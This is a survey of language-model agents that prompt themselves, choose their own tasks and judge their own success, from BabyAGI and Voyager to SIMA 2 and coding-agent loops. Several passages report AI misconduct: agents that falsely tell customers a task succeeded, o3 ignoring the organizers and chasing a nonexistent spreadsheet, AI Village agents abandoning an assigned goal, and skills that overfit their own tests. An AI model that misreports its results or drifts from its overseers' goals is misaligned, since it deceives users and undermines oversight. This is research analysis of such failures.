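*A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' ratings of mathematics problems with those of online volunteers and International Mathematical Olympiad competitors. Many models roughly agreed with people about which problems were interesting. But most did not reproduce the spread of human opinion, and their reasons for finding a problem interesting matched people's only weakly.

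Research proposals are a harder test, because even experts are uncertain of their value. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score proposals, discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. They kept only the 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers' judgements were strongly confident. They estimate that an experienced researcher would pick the preferred proposal in 77% of pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so in 60%. Random guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time, so the model's advantage over guessing is small.

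The model's low score may be partly due to the test conditions. One reader of *TASTE* objected that the human judges had only about ten minutes per proposal, and that the model wrote very little reasoning and could not search the web. More time might help both the judges and the model, and it is unclear which would improve more.

Models are better at proposing research than at evaluating it. In *rTaste* (2026), agents read a new paper and proposed five inexpensive follow-up experiments. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol produced most of the ideas that went beyond the paper in a non-obvious way, but the agents were worse at judging their own proposals than at making them. A judge can also accept too many unsound proposals to be a useful filter. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), Llama 3.3, an older open model, judged machine-learning proposals that experts had rated. It recognised every sound proposal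 but only 5.4% of the unsound ones. A more aggressive prompt raised that to 55.6%, but the model then recognised only 74.4% of the sound ones.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 proposals that six models wrote from the 2025 literature with papers that researchers published in 2026. The models took up the same tasks and methods as the researchers but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. Experts who did not know which proposals came from AI gave the lowest ratings to those that resembled no human paper. An unusual idea from a model was therefore more likely to be weak than to be an opportunity people had missed.

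Zhang and colleagues expected that any model of interestingness would develop flaws once a system optimized against it. For example, a generator trained to score well on the model could learn to produce tasks that the model rates as interesting but people don't. Zhang and colleagues proposed correcting the model regularly with human ratings. Those ratings would also be noisy, since *TASTE* estimates that experienced researchers miss the preferred proposal about a quarter of the time, even on pairs chosen for strong confidence.

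## Language-model agents that prompt themselves

In OMNI-EPIC, a language model wrote the tasks and simulated robots attempted them. In a *self-prompting loop*, one language model both writes the tasks and attempts them, and its output becomes its next instruction. Two programs of this kind, BabyAGI and AutoGPT, came out within days of each other in spring 2023.

### BabyAGI and AutoGPT

Yohei Nakajima, a partner at a venture capital firm in Seattle, had noticed people using ChatGPT as a "co-founder" for new businesses. He told Fortune (2023) that he thought it might be possible to automate the whole process and have GPT-4 run a company by itself. The script he published, which Nakajima describes in *babyagi* (2023), had only 105 lines of code. The user types an objective and, optionally, a first task. The script then repeats these steps:

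1. Take the first task off the list.
2. Send the model the objective and the task, and treat its reply as the result.
3. Store the result in a database that finds text by similarity of meaning.
4. Send the model the objective, the latest result and the unfinished tasks, and ask it for new tasks.
5. Ask the model to put the list in a new order.

The software library LangChain has its own version of BabyAGI. In a run shown in its *BabyAGI User Guide*, the objective was "Write a weather report for SF today", and the first task was to make a to-do list.

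| Turn | Task | Result | Tasks on the list afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Make a to-do list | Four steps, ending with publishing the report | 5 |
| 2 | Gather data on the day's temperature range | 55 to 68°F | 9 |
| 3 | Check the current weather | 65°F and clear, with a range of 60 to 70°F | Run stopped |

The model had no tools for looking up the weather, so it made up the temperatures. It also gave two different ranges, because LangChain's code includes the titles of earlier tasks in the prompt but not their results. On the third turn, the prompt listed gathering data on the temperature range as a completed task but didn't include the range itself.

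The list grew because each turn removes one task but can add any number, and the reordering prompt tells the model not to drop any. The second turn added five tasks, including a comparison with historical averages. It also added "determine the probability of precipitation", although the list already included collecting precipitation data and the prompt asked for tasks that did not overlap. Publishing the report moved from fifth place to ninth.

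The run ended only because it had a limit of three turns. Without a limit, it would have continued forever, since no step checks whether the report exists. In the first section's terms, each task has an encoding (the sentence on the list) but no goal-achievement function, so any reply counts as a result. Giving the model tools helps with the invented temperatures. LangChain's *BabyAGI* guide for JavaScript programmers adds them after showing that a run without them produces a task list and no concrete results. Even with tools, the loop would have no way to detect when it had finished.

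According to IBM's *What is AutoGPT?*, Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT on March 30, 2023. The user gives it one or more goals, and it then runs the loop of model and tools from the first section. In each cycle, the model writes out its reasoning before it names a command. For the weather objective, AutoGPT might search the web for a forecast in the first cycle and save the report to a file in the second.

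AutoGPT normally asks the user to approve each command. In continuous mode it runs commands without asking, which the developers advise against in the documentation because the agent may run forever or do things the user would not have authorized. AutoGPT later served as a baseline for agents in Minecraft.

*The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes both projects as attempts to build agents that generate goals and prompt themselves. This is accurate, but nearly all the goals are subgoals of an objective a person typed. If the user no longer wanted a weather report, the agent would have no reason to look up historical averages for San Francisco. The objective does leave the model some choice, which it used to add work that nobody needed.

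### An agent that writes its own task

Nachkov and colleagues removed the typed objective. Their agent, whose memory and task-writing step the first section described, ran on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. It could list, read and write files, and worked in the folder containing its own source code. The system prompt told it to be curious, explore its surroundings and write down its progress. Because the model could lose track of the format in a long conversation, the program inserted reminders before key steps, such as an instruction to generate the task now.

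The agent followed detailed user instructions well. It could open a file, solve the task inside and write the answer to another file. When a user asked it to find the program that modelled an agent and predict the next user query, it found the list of queries in the code and gave the right one. It did worse on vague requests, where it often gave up early or explored too little. It also failed at questions about itself. It correctly answered questions about "the agent" in the code files, but apparently did not connect that code with itself.

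When the user gave no task, the agent wrote its own tasks and solved them very well, but it chose them badly. Over several runs, it chose to write a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a prime-number checker, a temperature converter, a palindrome checker and several programs that checked for square or perfect numbers. These are common exercises in the text that models learn from. Nachkov and colleagues think that the model had probably never been trained to generate tasks, so it chose the ones it had seen most often.

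The prompt strongly affected which tasks the agent set itself. The agent did not look through its files unless the system prompt encouraged it to, and when it did, it often got stuck reading the same ones. It also sometimes repeated a task on the next run because it had not recorded finishing it, or had recorded the result without the task. Its choices were most varied when the prompt encouraged it to store the task, the action and the outcome together. When a user asked for more novel tasks, the agent adjusted on the next run, but it did not save the request, so the effect soon disappeared.

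These are qualitative observations of one small model, with no scores or comparison, so they don't show how much a larger model would improve the choices. Nachkov and colleagues expect that training could teach a model to choose tasks that build on one another. Because they think no system is absolutely open-ended, they wanted an agent whose behaviour *appears* unbounded despite the bounds set by its implementation. But this agent's behaviour looked narrow, although almost nothing in its instructions restricted its choice of task.

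### Swapping one goal for another

Larger models can also lose track of their task. Since April 2025, the organization AI Digest has run the AI Village, where models from several companies each have their own computer and share a group chat. The organizers usually set a goal, and the agents work on it for a few hours a day. Unlike BabyAGI in the weather example, these agents have tools, and they keep a written memory that they revise as they go.

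In August 2025, the organizers asked seven agents to complete as many games as possible in a week. Binksmith reports in *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants* that the agents had three hours a day over five days and won none. OpenAI's o3 barely played because it spent almost the whole week looking for an "environment matrix" spreadsheet that it believed it had worked on earlier, and that probably never existed. When the organizers told it on the first day to follow the goal, it played the puzzle game 2048 for one session, announced that it would continue, and then went straight back to spreadsheets.

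Binksmith suggests two causes. One is a general tendency in o3, which had previously described itself as the custodian of a master scoresheet and, in an earlier contest to run a merchandise store, spent days giving other agents technical support before opening a store. The other is o3's memory, because it had added the new goal to its notes without removing the old to-do items about the spreadsheet, and later treated those items as current.

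Qwen3-4B repeated tasks because its notes were incomplete, while o3 drifted because its notes contained too much. An agent can also lose instructions when it rewrites its notes. The organizers had told Gemini 2.5 Pro to assume that problems were its own mistakes, not bugs in the website, which helped while the instruction was at the top of its memory. After many rounds of compression, that part of the instruction was gone, and Gemini went back to reporting bugs everywhere.

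In September 2025, the goal was to hold a debate tournament. According to AI Digest's timeline of the project, the agents abandoned the debates to document supposed bugs, even though the organizer repeatedly told them to return. They then found that they could not reproduce 48% of the bugs they had reported. Later that month, after a series of personality tests, they began co-writing fiction with characters based on their test results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the timeline's summaries, which contain errors. For example, the summary of the games week says that an agent probably finished a game of Mahjong solitaire, but Binksmith found that it had never matched a pair of tiles.

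The search for the spreadsheet would pass the first section's test for a self-generated goal, since o3 kept searching although no request called for it. But no step in the loop selected the search as a goal. Each new prompt included the old notes, which had the same effect as an instruction. To find where an agent's goal came from, one therefore has to read its memory as well as the user's request. In other weeks, which a later section covers, the organizers let the agents choose their own goals.

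### Coding agents that continue automatically

By 2026, the main coding agents had a built-in way to keep working. OpenAI's agent Codex has a /goal command, which OpenAI's *Follow a goal* describes as suitable for many hours of unsupervised work. The user writes an objective and a stopping condition that Codex can verify, such as migrating a program to a new framework until all its screens look the same as before. OpenAI advises a goal bigger than one prompt but smaller than an open-ended backlog.

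The mechanism is close to the loops of 2023. As Willison explains in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* (2026), the software seems to rely mainly on prompts that it inserts automatically whenever the model finishes a turn. The loop continues until the model judges that it has met the goal or has used up its token budget. According to OpenAI's *Prompting*, the user's text is both the starting prompt and the criteria for completion, so the loop has the test that BabyAGI lacked. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a command with the same name. Each time Claude tries to stop, a second model checks whether the goal is met and, if not, sends Claude back to work, up to a turn limit that the user can set.

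The security company Trail of Bits used Codex to look for bugs in some of the world's most heavily audited open-source software. *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that /goal found every bug the company's researchers submitted for the programming language Rust, including two serious ones that Rust's developers have since fixed. This shows that such a loop can do valuable work on an open-ended objective, but not how often a run found nothing, because the report counts only submitted bugs. The researchers also found that good results depended on the prompt, the scope and the number of outcomes requested per run.

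A long run eventually fills the model's context, and Codex then compacts the conversation to make room. *Codex CLI /goal* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a known fault in which the automatic prompt disappears after compaction, leaving the agent without guardrails mid-turn. Vaughan recommends splitting a large goal into smaller ones with tighter budgets.

### Agents that wake themselves up

Other loops run on a schedule. In Claude Code, the command /loop repeats a prompt at a fixed interval or lets the model choose the next delay, from a minute to an hour, based on what it just observed. If the user gives no prompt, a built-in one tells the model to continue unfinished work from the conversation, then look after the current pull request (a proposed change to the code), and finally run cleanup passes such as bug hunts. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude must not start new initiatives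 outside that scope, and may push or delete code only to continue something the user has already authorized. Recurring tasks expire after seven days so that a forgotten loop cannot run indefinitely.

Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026), by Delba de Oliveira and Michael Segner, sorts loops by what the user hands over to the agent: the checking, the decision to stop, the timing or, in the most autonomous kind, the prompt itself. In their example of the last kind, a person still tells Claude to check a feedback channel every hour and deal with every bug report it finds. Claude decides how to fix each bug, but the person chose the goal of fixing bugs.

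Codex can also write prompts for its own future runs. A user describes a recurring job, and Codex drafts the instruction and can update it later when the job changes. In one example from OpenAI's *Automations*, the prompt is to read the past day's sessions and improve Codex's stored skills, or add new ones, but only if there is a good reason. Codex therefore decides whether to change anything and what to change.

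OpenClaw, a program that gives an AI agent access to everything on a user's computer, used a broader prompt for its scheduled runs. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* describes a "heartbeat" that woke the agent every 30 minutes by default. Its prompt told the agent to read and follow a checklist if one existed, not to "infer or repeat old tasks from prior chats", and to send a fixed reply if nothing needed attention. The ban on old tasks addresses the kind of mistake that o3 made with its spreadsheet. To save money, OpenClaw skipped the run if the checklist was empty. If the file was missing, the agent still ran and the model decided what to do, so deleting the checklist gave the agent more freedom than emptying it.

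OpenClaw has since replaced the heartbeat with ordinary scheduled jobs. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, the first setup creates one job, "Proactive check", which runs every 30 minutes when the agent is idle. The user can edit, disable or delete it, and the software will not create it again. While a job runs, the agent can change its own later instructions by rewriting the job's private notes, which become part of the next prompt.

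Some OpenClaw agents have also joined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. *Into the mist* reports that popular posts on February 1, 2026 included speculation that agents should treat Claude as a god, reflections on how it feels to switch underlying models, warnings about security flaws in OpenClaw, and cryptocurrency scams. Its author, Clark, who works at Anthropic, presents the site as a conversation driven by agents instead of people. But an owner can tell an agent what to post about, and the result may look just like a post the agent came up with itself. To tell them apart, a reader would need to see the agent's prompts and notes.

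## Voyager's automatic curriculum in Minecraft

Minecraft puts players in a world of blocks and sets them no goal. They can dig up materials, make tools, fight monsters or build a house. In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) used the game to test an agent that receives no tasks from a user. (This is not the Wang who led POET.) Voyager became the best-known language-model agent that sets its own tasks. Its prompts are public, so readers can see how much the people who wrote them influenced each choice of task.

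Voyager runs on GPT-4 and never changes the model's weights, so it stores what it learns as text, in a record of past tasks and a growing collection of programs.

### One cycle

Each cycle starts with a prompt that asks GPT-4 for the next task. The prompt opens with a fixed goal to "discover as many diverse things as possible", complete a wide range of tasks and become the best player. It is written as if by a player who has this goal, with GPT-4 as a mentor who only suggests what the player should do next.

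The prompt then lists what the agent carries and wears, the blocks and creatures within 32 blocks of it, the terrain, the time of day, and its health and hunger. It also lists the tasks the agent has completed and those that were too hard. A cheaper model, GPT-3.5, adds five to ten questions, such as which ores a sparse jungle contains, and answers them using a Minecraft wiki.

Voyager adds most of this information to the prompt gradually. At first, the prompt covers only basic materials and tools, equipment, nearby blocks and position. It then adds creatures after five completed tasks, the full inventory after seven, and health, hunger and the questions after fifteen. The agent tends to start with basic skills because GPT-4 is unlikely to suggest fighting a zombie that the prompt doesn't mention.

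GPT-4 reasons about the agent's progress, then names one task in a fixed format, such as "Craft [quantity] [item]". Another prompt asks GPT-4 to write a JavaScript program for the task. In an example from the paper, the first program for crafting a stone shovel fails, and the game reports that the shovel needs two more sticks and the sticks need two more planks. GPT-4 rewrites the program to check for sticks and planks first and to chop wood if there are too few. GPT-4 also receives programming errors as feedback. When it tried to craft an "acacia axe", which is not in the game, the error message led it to craft a wooden axe instead.

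After each attempt, GPT-4, given a separate prompt, judges whether the task is complete. Voyager gets four attempts at a task. If they all fail, Voyager adds the task to its list of failures and the curriculum proposes another, though it can return to the failed one later.

Voyager stores each successful program in a *skill library*, along with a short description written by GPT-3.5. For each new task, it retrieves the five programs whose descriptions best match a rough plan for the task. In a check of 309 retrievals, the relevant program was among the five 96.5% of the time. Programs can also call each other. For instance, if the player has no logs, the program that makes planks calls another that chops down a tree.

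### The results in 2023

Wang and colleagues ran Voyager three times, with 160 rounds of prompting per run. It collected 63, 58 and 67 kinds of item, an average of 63. They also adapted three existing methods to the game and instructed them to get as many items as possible. AutoGPT collected 11, 22 and 25 kinds, so Voyager found about 3.3 times as many on average. Neither ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and acting, nor Reflexion, which adds reflection on mistakes, collected more than five kinds in any run.

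Minecraft's tools come in levels, from wood through stone and iron to diamond. The table shows how many rounds of prompting each agent needed to make its first tool at each level, averaged over the runs that reached that level.

| Agent | Wooden | Stone | Iron | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 6 | 11 | 21 | 102 (one run of three) |
| Voyager without the skill library | 7 | 9 | 29 | Never |
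| AutoGPT | 92 | 94 | 135 | Never |
| ReAct and Reflexion | Never | Never | Never | Never |

Voyager reached wooden tools 15.3 times faster than AutoGPT, stone tools 8.5 times faster and iron tools 6.4 times faster. These ratios are very rough because each system was run only three times, and AutoGPT's average for wooden tools was 92 rounds, plus or minus 72. The published list of items from AutoGPT's first run includes no tools, but in the table all three runs reached iron tools, so the lists and the table may come from different runs.

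The skill library made little difference at first, and Voyager reached stone tools slightly sooner without it. Later, the version without the library found fewer and fewer new items. The library also helped in new worlds. In one test, Voyager started in a new world with an empty inventory and four tasks it had not seen, such as making a compass. It solved all four in each of three attempts. AutoGPT solved none of them in 50 rounds, but with Voyager's library it succeeded in 4 of 12 attempts.

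Voyager acted through Mineflayer, a programming interface for Minecraft, and functions that the researchers built on top of it. One call to `mineBlock` made the agent find the right blocks, walk to them, dig them out and collect them. If the agent died, it came back to life nearby with its inventory intact. Wang and colleagues therefore did not compare Voyager with agents that play from the screen using a keyboard and mouse. They wanted to test GPT-4's ability to keep learning, rather than vision or motor control.

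### Replacing the curriculum

In two experiments, the researchers replaced Voyager's automatic curriculum and kept the rest of the system. In the first, they picked each task at random from 101 items that Voyager had obtained before. The agent obtained 93% fewer items, about four in total. All of these tasks were possible, so the problem was their order. An agent with nothing in its inventory might draw "diamond sword" and use up its attempts on it.

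In the second experiment, the researchers wrote a ten-step curriculum by hand, beginning with three wood logs and ending with one diamond. The agent again found fewer kinds of items than with the automatic curriculum, but a list that aims at one diamond is a weak baseline for measuring variety. An expert could write a much longer list, though Wang and colleagues object that this takes a lot of knowledge of the game and that a fixed list can't adapt to where the agent is. For example, an agent that starts in a desert should collect sand and cactus before looking for iron.

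The two experiments show that a sensible task order matters a great deal, but not whether a language model orders tasks better than a formula would. Neither compared GPT-4's choices with a rule based on learning progress or success rates. An earlier Minecraft agent had used success rates, but only to choose from a fixed set of items.

A good curriculum was also not enough by itself. The full system found 5.7 times as many items as a version in which GPT-4 still chose the tasks but GPT-3.5 wrote the code.

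### What narrowed the choice of goals

One of the eight rules after the standing instruction in the prompt is that the next task should not be too hard. The rule doesn't define "too hard", and Voyager computes no success rates, so GPT-4 has to judge difficulty from the lists of completed and failed tasks. It sometimes misjudged and proposed making a "copper sword", which does not exist in the game. IMAGINE, the agent that invented goals by swapping words, made the same kind of mistake when it tried to grow a lamp.

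Another rule bans all tasks that involve placing, building, planting or trading, because Voyager could not see the screen and its text description of the player's status was not enough to check them. The prompt also forbids digging a shelter, even at night, because the player should be out exploring. As a result, Voyager never chose to build anything for its own sake, even though it was told to do as many diverse things as possible and people play Minecraft largely for the building. It did build a house and a portal when a person judged the results or broke the job into small steps.

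GPT-4 also knew a lot about Minecraft before it started. Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Lomekwi*, argue that this made part of the discovery trivial. A new player has to discover that zombies drop rotten flesh, but GPT-4 knew it from its training data. They built a game that labels every object with a random letter, so that such knowledge doesn't help. The agent has to open 9 to 11 locked doors in a limited number of moves. Examining a door yields a random key and a fragment of a machine. The agent can keep collecting keys this way, or combine the right two fragments into a machine that produces the key to any door.

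Larger models generally won more often, but they were less likely to build the machine once they held the right fragments. Claude Opus 4.8 built it less often than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. This is only indirect evidence about Voyager, because the researchers set the goal and tested whether the model would notice an opportunity. But a curriculum written by a language model can only include tasks the model notices, so Voyager's success in a famous game may be weak evidence of how it would choose tasks in an unfamiliar one.

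Minecraft's rules also impose an order, since a player needs a stone pickaxe to mine iron and an iron one to mine diamonds. Voyager's three runs crossed different terrain, with one finding cactus and bamboo in a desert and another collecting snowballs on snowy plains. All three still ended up with an iron pickaxe, an iron sword, a shield and a full set of iron armour. The game's rules and GPT-4's knowledge of how people play both favour these items, and three runs are too few to tell which mattered more.

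### The skill library after Voyager

Later work removed some of these limits. *VoyagerVision* (2025) gave the agent images of the game, so that building tasks could enter its curriculum.

Voyager's skill library has spread further than its curriculum. *EvoSkill* (2026) traces Agent Skills, the format that Claude Code and other coding agents use, back to that library. Each skill is a folder with a file of instructions and sometimes scripts, which the agent opens when it needs them. People still write most of these skills by hand, and users still set most of the tasks. Voyager reused only programs it wrote and checked itself, whereas a coding agent may load a skill written by a stranger. *Bilevel Optimization of Agent Skills via Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) notes that skills help much more on some tasks than on others, and that security researchers have found vulnerabilities and malicious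 patterns in published skills.

### SIMA 2

The clearest successor to the curriculum is the self-improvement loop in Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025). SIMA 2 plays many 3D games as a person does, using video of the screen, a keyboard and a mouse. The team started with a small Gemini model and trained it mostly on recordings of people playing. Without this training, the small model succeeded at 3.2% of the test tasks, and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0%. Knowledge about games is not enough to choose the right keys to press, a problem that Mineflayer had solved for Voyager.

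In the loop, one Gemini model, the *task setter*, follows the running game and proposes a task that the agent can probably achieve from where it is. The agent tries the task, and another Gemini model scores the video of the attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. SIMA 2 then trains on its scored attempts, so its new skills are stored in the model's weights, whereas Voyager stored its skills as programs that a person could read.

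The team tested this in ASKA, a Viking survival game that the agent had not trained on. They first replaced the task setter with a fixed list of tasks, such as gathering berries or putting out a campfire. Initially, the agent succeeded at less than a quarter of them. After several rounds of training on its own attempts, it scored above 50 on all of them, and its average was higher than that of experienced human players. However, the same model produced both these scores and the training signal, so part of the gain may come from the agent learning to do what that model scores highly.

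The team then turned on the task setter and prompted it to concentrate on skills that help a player advance, such as crafting and building. It could also revisit skills on which the agent had scored poorly. For example, ASKA's crafting menu is unlike those in the games SIMA 2 had trained on, and the agent learned to use it after a lot of practice on tasks from the task setter. To test the improved agent, a person gave it instructions that followed ASKA's technology tree. The agent built a shelter within an hour and got much further than SIMA 2 had before the extra training. This result does not depend on the scoring model.

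Voyager worked only on tasks it set itself, and its designers counted whatever it found. SIMA 2 instead uses self-set tasks as practice, and its designers judge it by how well it then follows a person's instructions. They used a single prompt to steer the task setter towards progress in the game, and they note that changing this prompt readily changes the mix of tasks.

SIMA 2 has also played Minecraft without training on it. It completed tasks in 26 of the 50 categories the team tested, including mining coal and fighting zombies. The previous version, SIMA 1, completed tasks in two. SIMA 2 still struggles with long, multi-step tasks, and its memory of recent events is short.

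Voyager had one world, whose supply of items and tools eventually runs out. The SIMA Team also trained their agent in worlds generated by Genie 3, a model that turns a text description into a scene the agent can walk through. The agent practised in city scenes, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a candy store. Its scores rose on nearly all of these tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most test tasks in natural landscapes it had not seen. Google DeepMind (2025) adds that an agent's own experience can help train the next version of SIMA. In October 2026, *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced a successor to Genie 3 with sound and more advanced physics. As new worlds become easier to generate, an agent like SIMA 2 is less likely to run out of places to practise, and its progress depends more on whether the model that scores its attempts can tell success from failure.

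## How agents check whether they have met their own goals

When a person sets a task, somebody can usually write a test for success beforehand, but an agent that invents its own goal has no test ready. If Voyager chooses to kill a zombie, for example, it must then create a way to check whether the zombie is dead or use an existing one. *Self-verification* is the agent's own judgement of whether it completed a task it set itself.

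The verdict on one attempt can affect what the agent learns later. Voyager stores a program once its judge approves it, and SIMA 2 trains on the scores its judge gives. If the judge mistakes a failure for a success, Voyager can store a program that doesn't work, and SIMA 2 can train on a failed attempt as if it had succeeded. Later skills may then depend on the faulty one.

### Four kinds of judge

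| Judge | What goes in | What comes out | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded test | Data that the simulator records, such as the ball's position | Pass or fail | The attempt meets the rule but not its purpose, as when the ball stops just outside the box but within the allowed distance |
| Learned reward model | A scene or video, and a goal in words | A score, or yes or no | The scene or the goal differs too much from the training examples |
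| Language model reading the record | The goal, and a text account of the attempt or its result | A verdict, often with reasons | The account leaves something out, or claims a success that did not happen |
| Executable check written with the goal | The files, outputs or state that the attempt leaves behind | Pass or fail | The check is too loose, too strict or tests the wrong thing |

Hand-coded tests are the most dependable check, but people have to write them. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) cites five months of human effort to produce the data for AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated email, payment and shopping apps. No team can put in that much work for goals an agent makes up as it goes along.

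IMAGINE, the agent that invented goals by swapping words, learned its test instead. It trained a classifier on the simulated caregiver's descriptions of which sentences were true of which scenes. The classifier could then judge sentences that the caregiver had never used, such as those about growing plants, but only if they were close to its training examples. *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2023) gives this limit as one reason why IMAGINE could only invent slight variations on the goals it already knew. The paper also notes that ELLM, which rewards an agent when a caption of its behaviour resembles the suggested goal, can only reward behaviour that the captioning system can describe.

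### Voyager's critic

Voyager uses a second instance of GPT-4, with its own prompt, to judge whether a task is complete. After each program runs, this *critic* receives the task, general advice on how to do it, and the player's status, including the inventory, equipment, health, hunger, position and nearby blocks. It does not receive the program. It returns its reasoning, a verdict of true or false and, after a failure, a critique that goes into the prompt for the next version of the program.

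The critic's prompt teaches it to judge by example:

| Task | What the critic sees | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Mine 3 wood logs | 2 oak logs and 2 spruce logs | Success, because exceeding the target counts |
| Craft a wooden pickaxe | A crafting table, planks and sticks, but no pickaxe | Failure, with advice to craft it from 3 planks and 2 sticks |
| Kill 1 zombie | Rotten flesh in the inventory | Success |
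| Eat 1 item of food | A full hunger bar | Success |

In the last two examples, the critic infers an event from its effects. It sees only the final status, which doesn't show whether the rotten flesh came from this zombie or an earlier one, or whether the hunger bar was already full. The critic can also miss a real success. Wang and colleagues report that it sometimes failed to recognise spider string as evidence that the agent had beaten a spider.

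With its critic removed, Voyager wrote and revised its code for four rounds on every task and found 73% fewer kinds of item, a larger drop than from removing either the game's messages or the programming errors. Part of the loss probably comes from wasted rounds. At four rounds per task, a run of 160 rounds covers only 40 tasks, while the full system moves on as soon as the critic approves. The experiment shows that a stopping signal and a critique are valuable, but it doesn't measure how often the critic's verdicts were right.

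Wang and colleagues gave Reflexion the same critic, and the agent still found hardly any items, so a critic is little help to an agent that chooses its tasks badly. Their version of AutoGPT counted a subgoal as complete if the program ran without an error, even if the program had not achieved the subgoal.

The critic's limits also restricted which goals Voyager could choose, because they led to the curriculum prompt's ban on placing, building, planting and trading. The ban excluded some goals that the critic could have judged, at least roughly. For example, the critic's own prompt includes a planting task, which it should approve if there is farmland and wheat nearby, although the wheat might have been there before.

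Voyager already had functions for placing blocks, and it could build once people acted as the critic. Its curriculum probably left out building more because Voyager couldn't judge the results than because it lacked the skill.

### LMA3: one model proposes, describes and judges

Colas and colleagues removed most of these limits by giving a language model nearly all the work on goals. Their agent, LMA3, acts in a text-based kitchen with furniture, tools and ingredients, and each episode lasts 25 steps. ChatGPT has three roles, each with its own prompt:

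1. The *goal generator* reads the transcript of the last episode and up to 60 goals that the agent has already reached. It proposes a new goal and splits it into two to four of those known goals.
2. The *relabeler* reads the transcript of the new attempt and lists up to ten things that the agent achieved, with the step at which each one happened.
3. The *reward function* reads the same transcript and decides whether the agent reached the proposed goal, each of its subgoals and each item on the relabeler's list.

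The third role also guards against the relabeler reporting goals that the agent did not achieve. If a goal passes, the agent stores the shortest sequence of actions that has reached it. The kitchen is the same in every episode, so the agent can replay the sequence. For the first 4,000 episodes, the agent practises only goals that the relabeler has found. After that, it also practises goals from the goal generator.

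LMA3 collected about 9,000 different goal descriptions in 10,000 episodes. Some were ordinary, such as slicing a potato, but others were more unusual, such as "waste food" or putting an ingredient on a dining chair instead of the counter. An engineer probably wouldn't write tests for the unusual ones, and people might disagree about what counts as wasting food.

To compare LMA3 with a conventional agent, the researchers wrote tests for 69 goals, mostly by combining each action with each suitable object. LMA3 had no access to these tests during training. When the researchers later used them to search its stored action sequences, they found sequences that achieved about 98% of the goals. The agent's own labels gave a lower score because the relabeler had often described something else that happened in the same episode.

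People then labelled 100 transcripts to check the reward function, and found that the agent had succeeded in 56 and failed in 44. ChatGPT wrongly passed 9% of the failures and wrongly rejected 9% of the successes. The error rate on failures is rough because it comes from only four transcripts. The check on the relabeler may also be weaker than it looks, because the same model reading the same transcript can make the same mistake twice.

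### How many verified skills are false

The share of false skills in an agent's collection depends on how often the agent succeeds as well as how often its judge passes failures. A judge that passes 9% of failures will therefore not necessarily produce a collection in which 9% of the skills are false. Suppose an agent succeeds in 50 of 100 attempts at new goals, and its judge passes every success and 20% of the failures. The agent ends up with 50 real skills and 10 false ones, so 10 of its 60 "verified" skills, or 17%, are false.

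In general, if $p$ is the true success rate, $t$ the share of successes that the judge passes and $f$ the share of failures that it passes, then

$$\text{false share} = \frac{f(1-p)}{f(1-p) + t\,p}$$

The table applies this formula to the judge in the example and to one with the error rates measured for LMA3.

| True success rate | False share if the judge passes all successes and 20% of failures | False share with LMA3's error rates |
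|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 2% |
| 50% | 17% | 9% |
| 20% | 44% | 28% |
| 10% | 64% | 47% |

The judge is the same in every row, but its positive verdicts are much less reliable when success is rare. This is a particular problem for agents that look for goals at the edge of their ability.

Repeated attempts make a false approval more likely. Voyager gets four tries at a task. If it cannot do the task and its judge wrongly passes 20% of failures, the judge will approve at least one of the four tries 59% of the time, assuming its errors are independent. If the judge makes the same error on every try, the figure falls towards 20%. False skills also spread when programs call one another. If one in six stored skills is false, a new program that calls three stored skills has a 42% chance of depending on at least one false skill.

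*OpenSkill* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that receives a task from a user but no test for it. The agent looks up relevant documentation and writes itself a set of instructions, called a skill. A separate session of the model writes executable tests from facts it has found online, such as the known number of rows in a public dataset. The agent revises the skill until it passes these tests or has used up three rounds. The researchers then run hidden tests that people wrote.

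Across 84 tasks, 58 skills passed the agent's own tests, but 25 of those (43%) scored zero on the hidden tests. About half of all the skills failed the hidden tests, as in the example above, but the agent's own tests passed 58% of these failures, compared with 20% in the example. A skill that passed the agent's own tests had a 57% chance of being good, compared with 49% for all skills.

In a sample of 15 tasks, the agent's tests addressed 89% of what the hidden tests were meant to check. But a test that checks the right thing can still accept a wrong answer.

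Adding even this weak judge to a version without online research raised its score on a benchmark of social reasoning from 74.5% to 80.8%. But when Yan and colleagues allowed the full system ten rounds of revision instead of three, its score fell from 82.7% to 78.0%, probably because the skills had begun to fit the quirks of the tests.

*SoK* (2026), an overview of agent skills, reports a benchmark on which agents scored 1.3 points lower on average with skills they had written themselves than with no skills. It contrasts this with Voyager, which could run each program in the game before storing it. According to *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), some checking before a skill enters the library usually beats none, though more checking is not always better. *Skill-V* (2026) also checks skills after they are stored. It stores each skill with testable conditions and revises the skill when those conditions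 disagree with the outcome of a task, which requires a reliable outcome for comparison.

### Agents that report success after failing

A language model that judges from a transcript whether an agent met its goal may be relying on the agent's false account of its work. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations by agents from eight model families. In a typical *false success*, an airline agent tells the customer that a refund is on its way, but the database has no record of one.

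The agents failed in 1,730 conversations and falsely reported success in 616 of them. They succeeded in another 8,146, so about 7% of the apparent successes were false. The share of failures that ended in a false report ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, whose reasoning tended to explain why an action should have worked instead of checking that it had.

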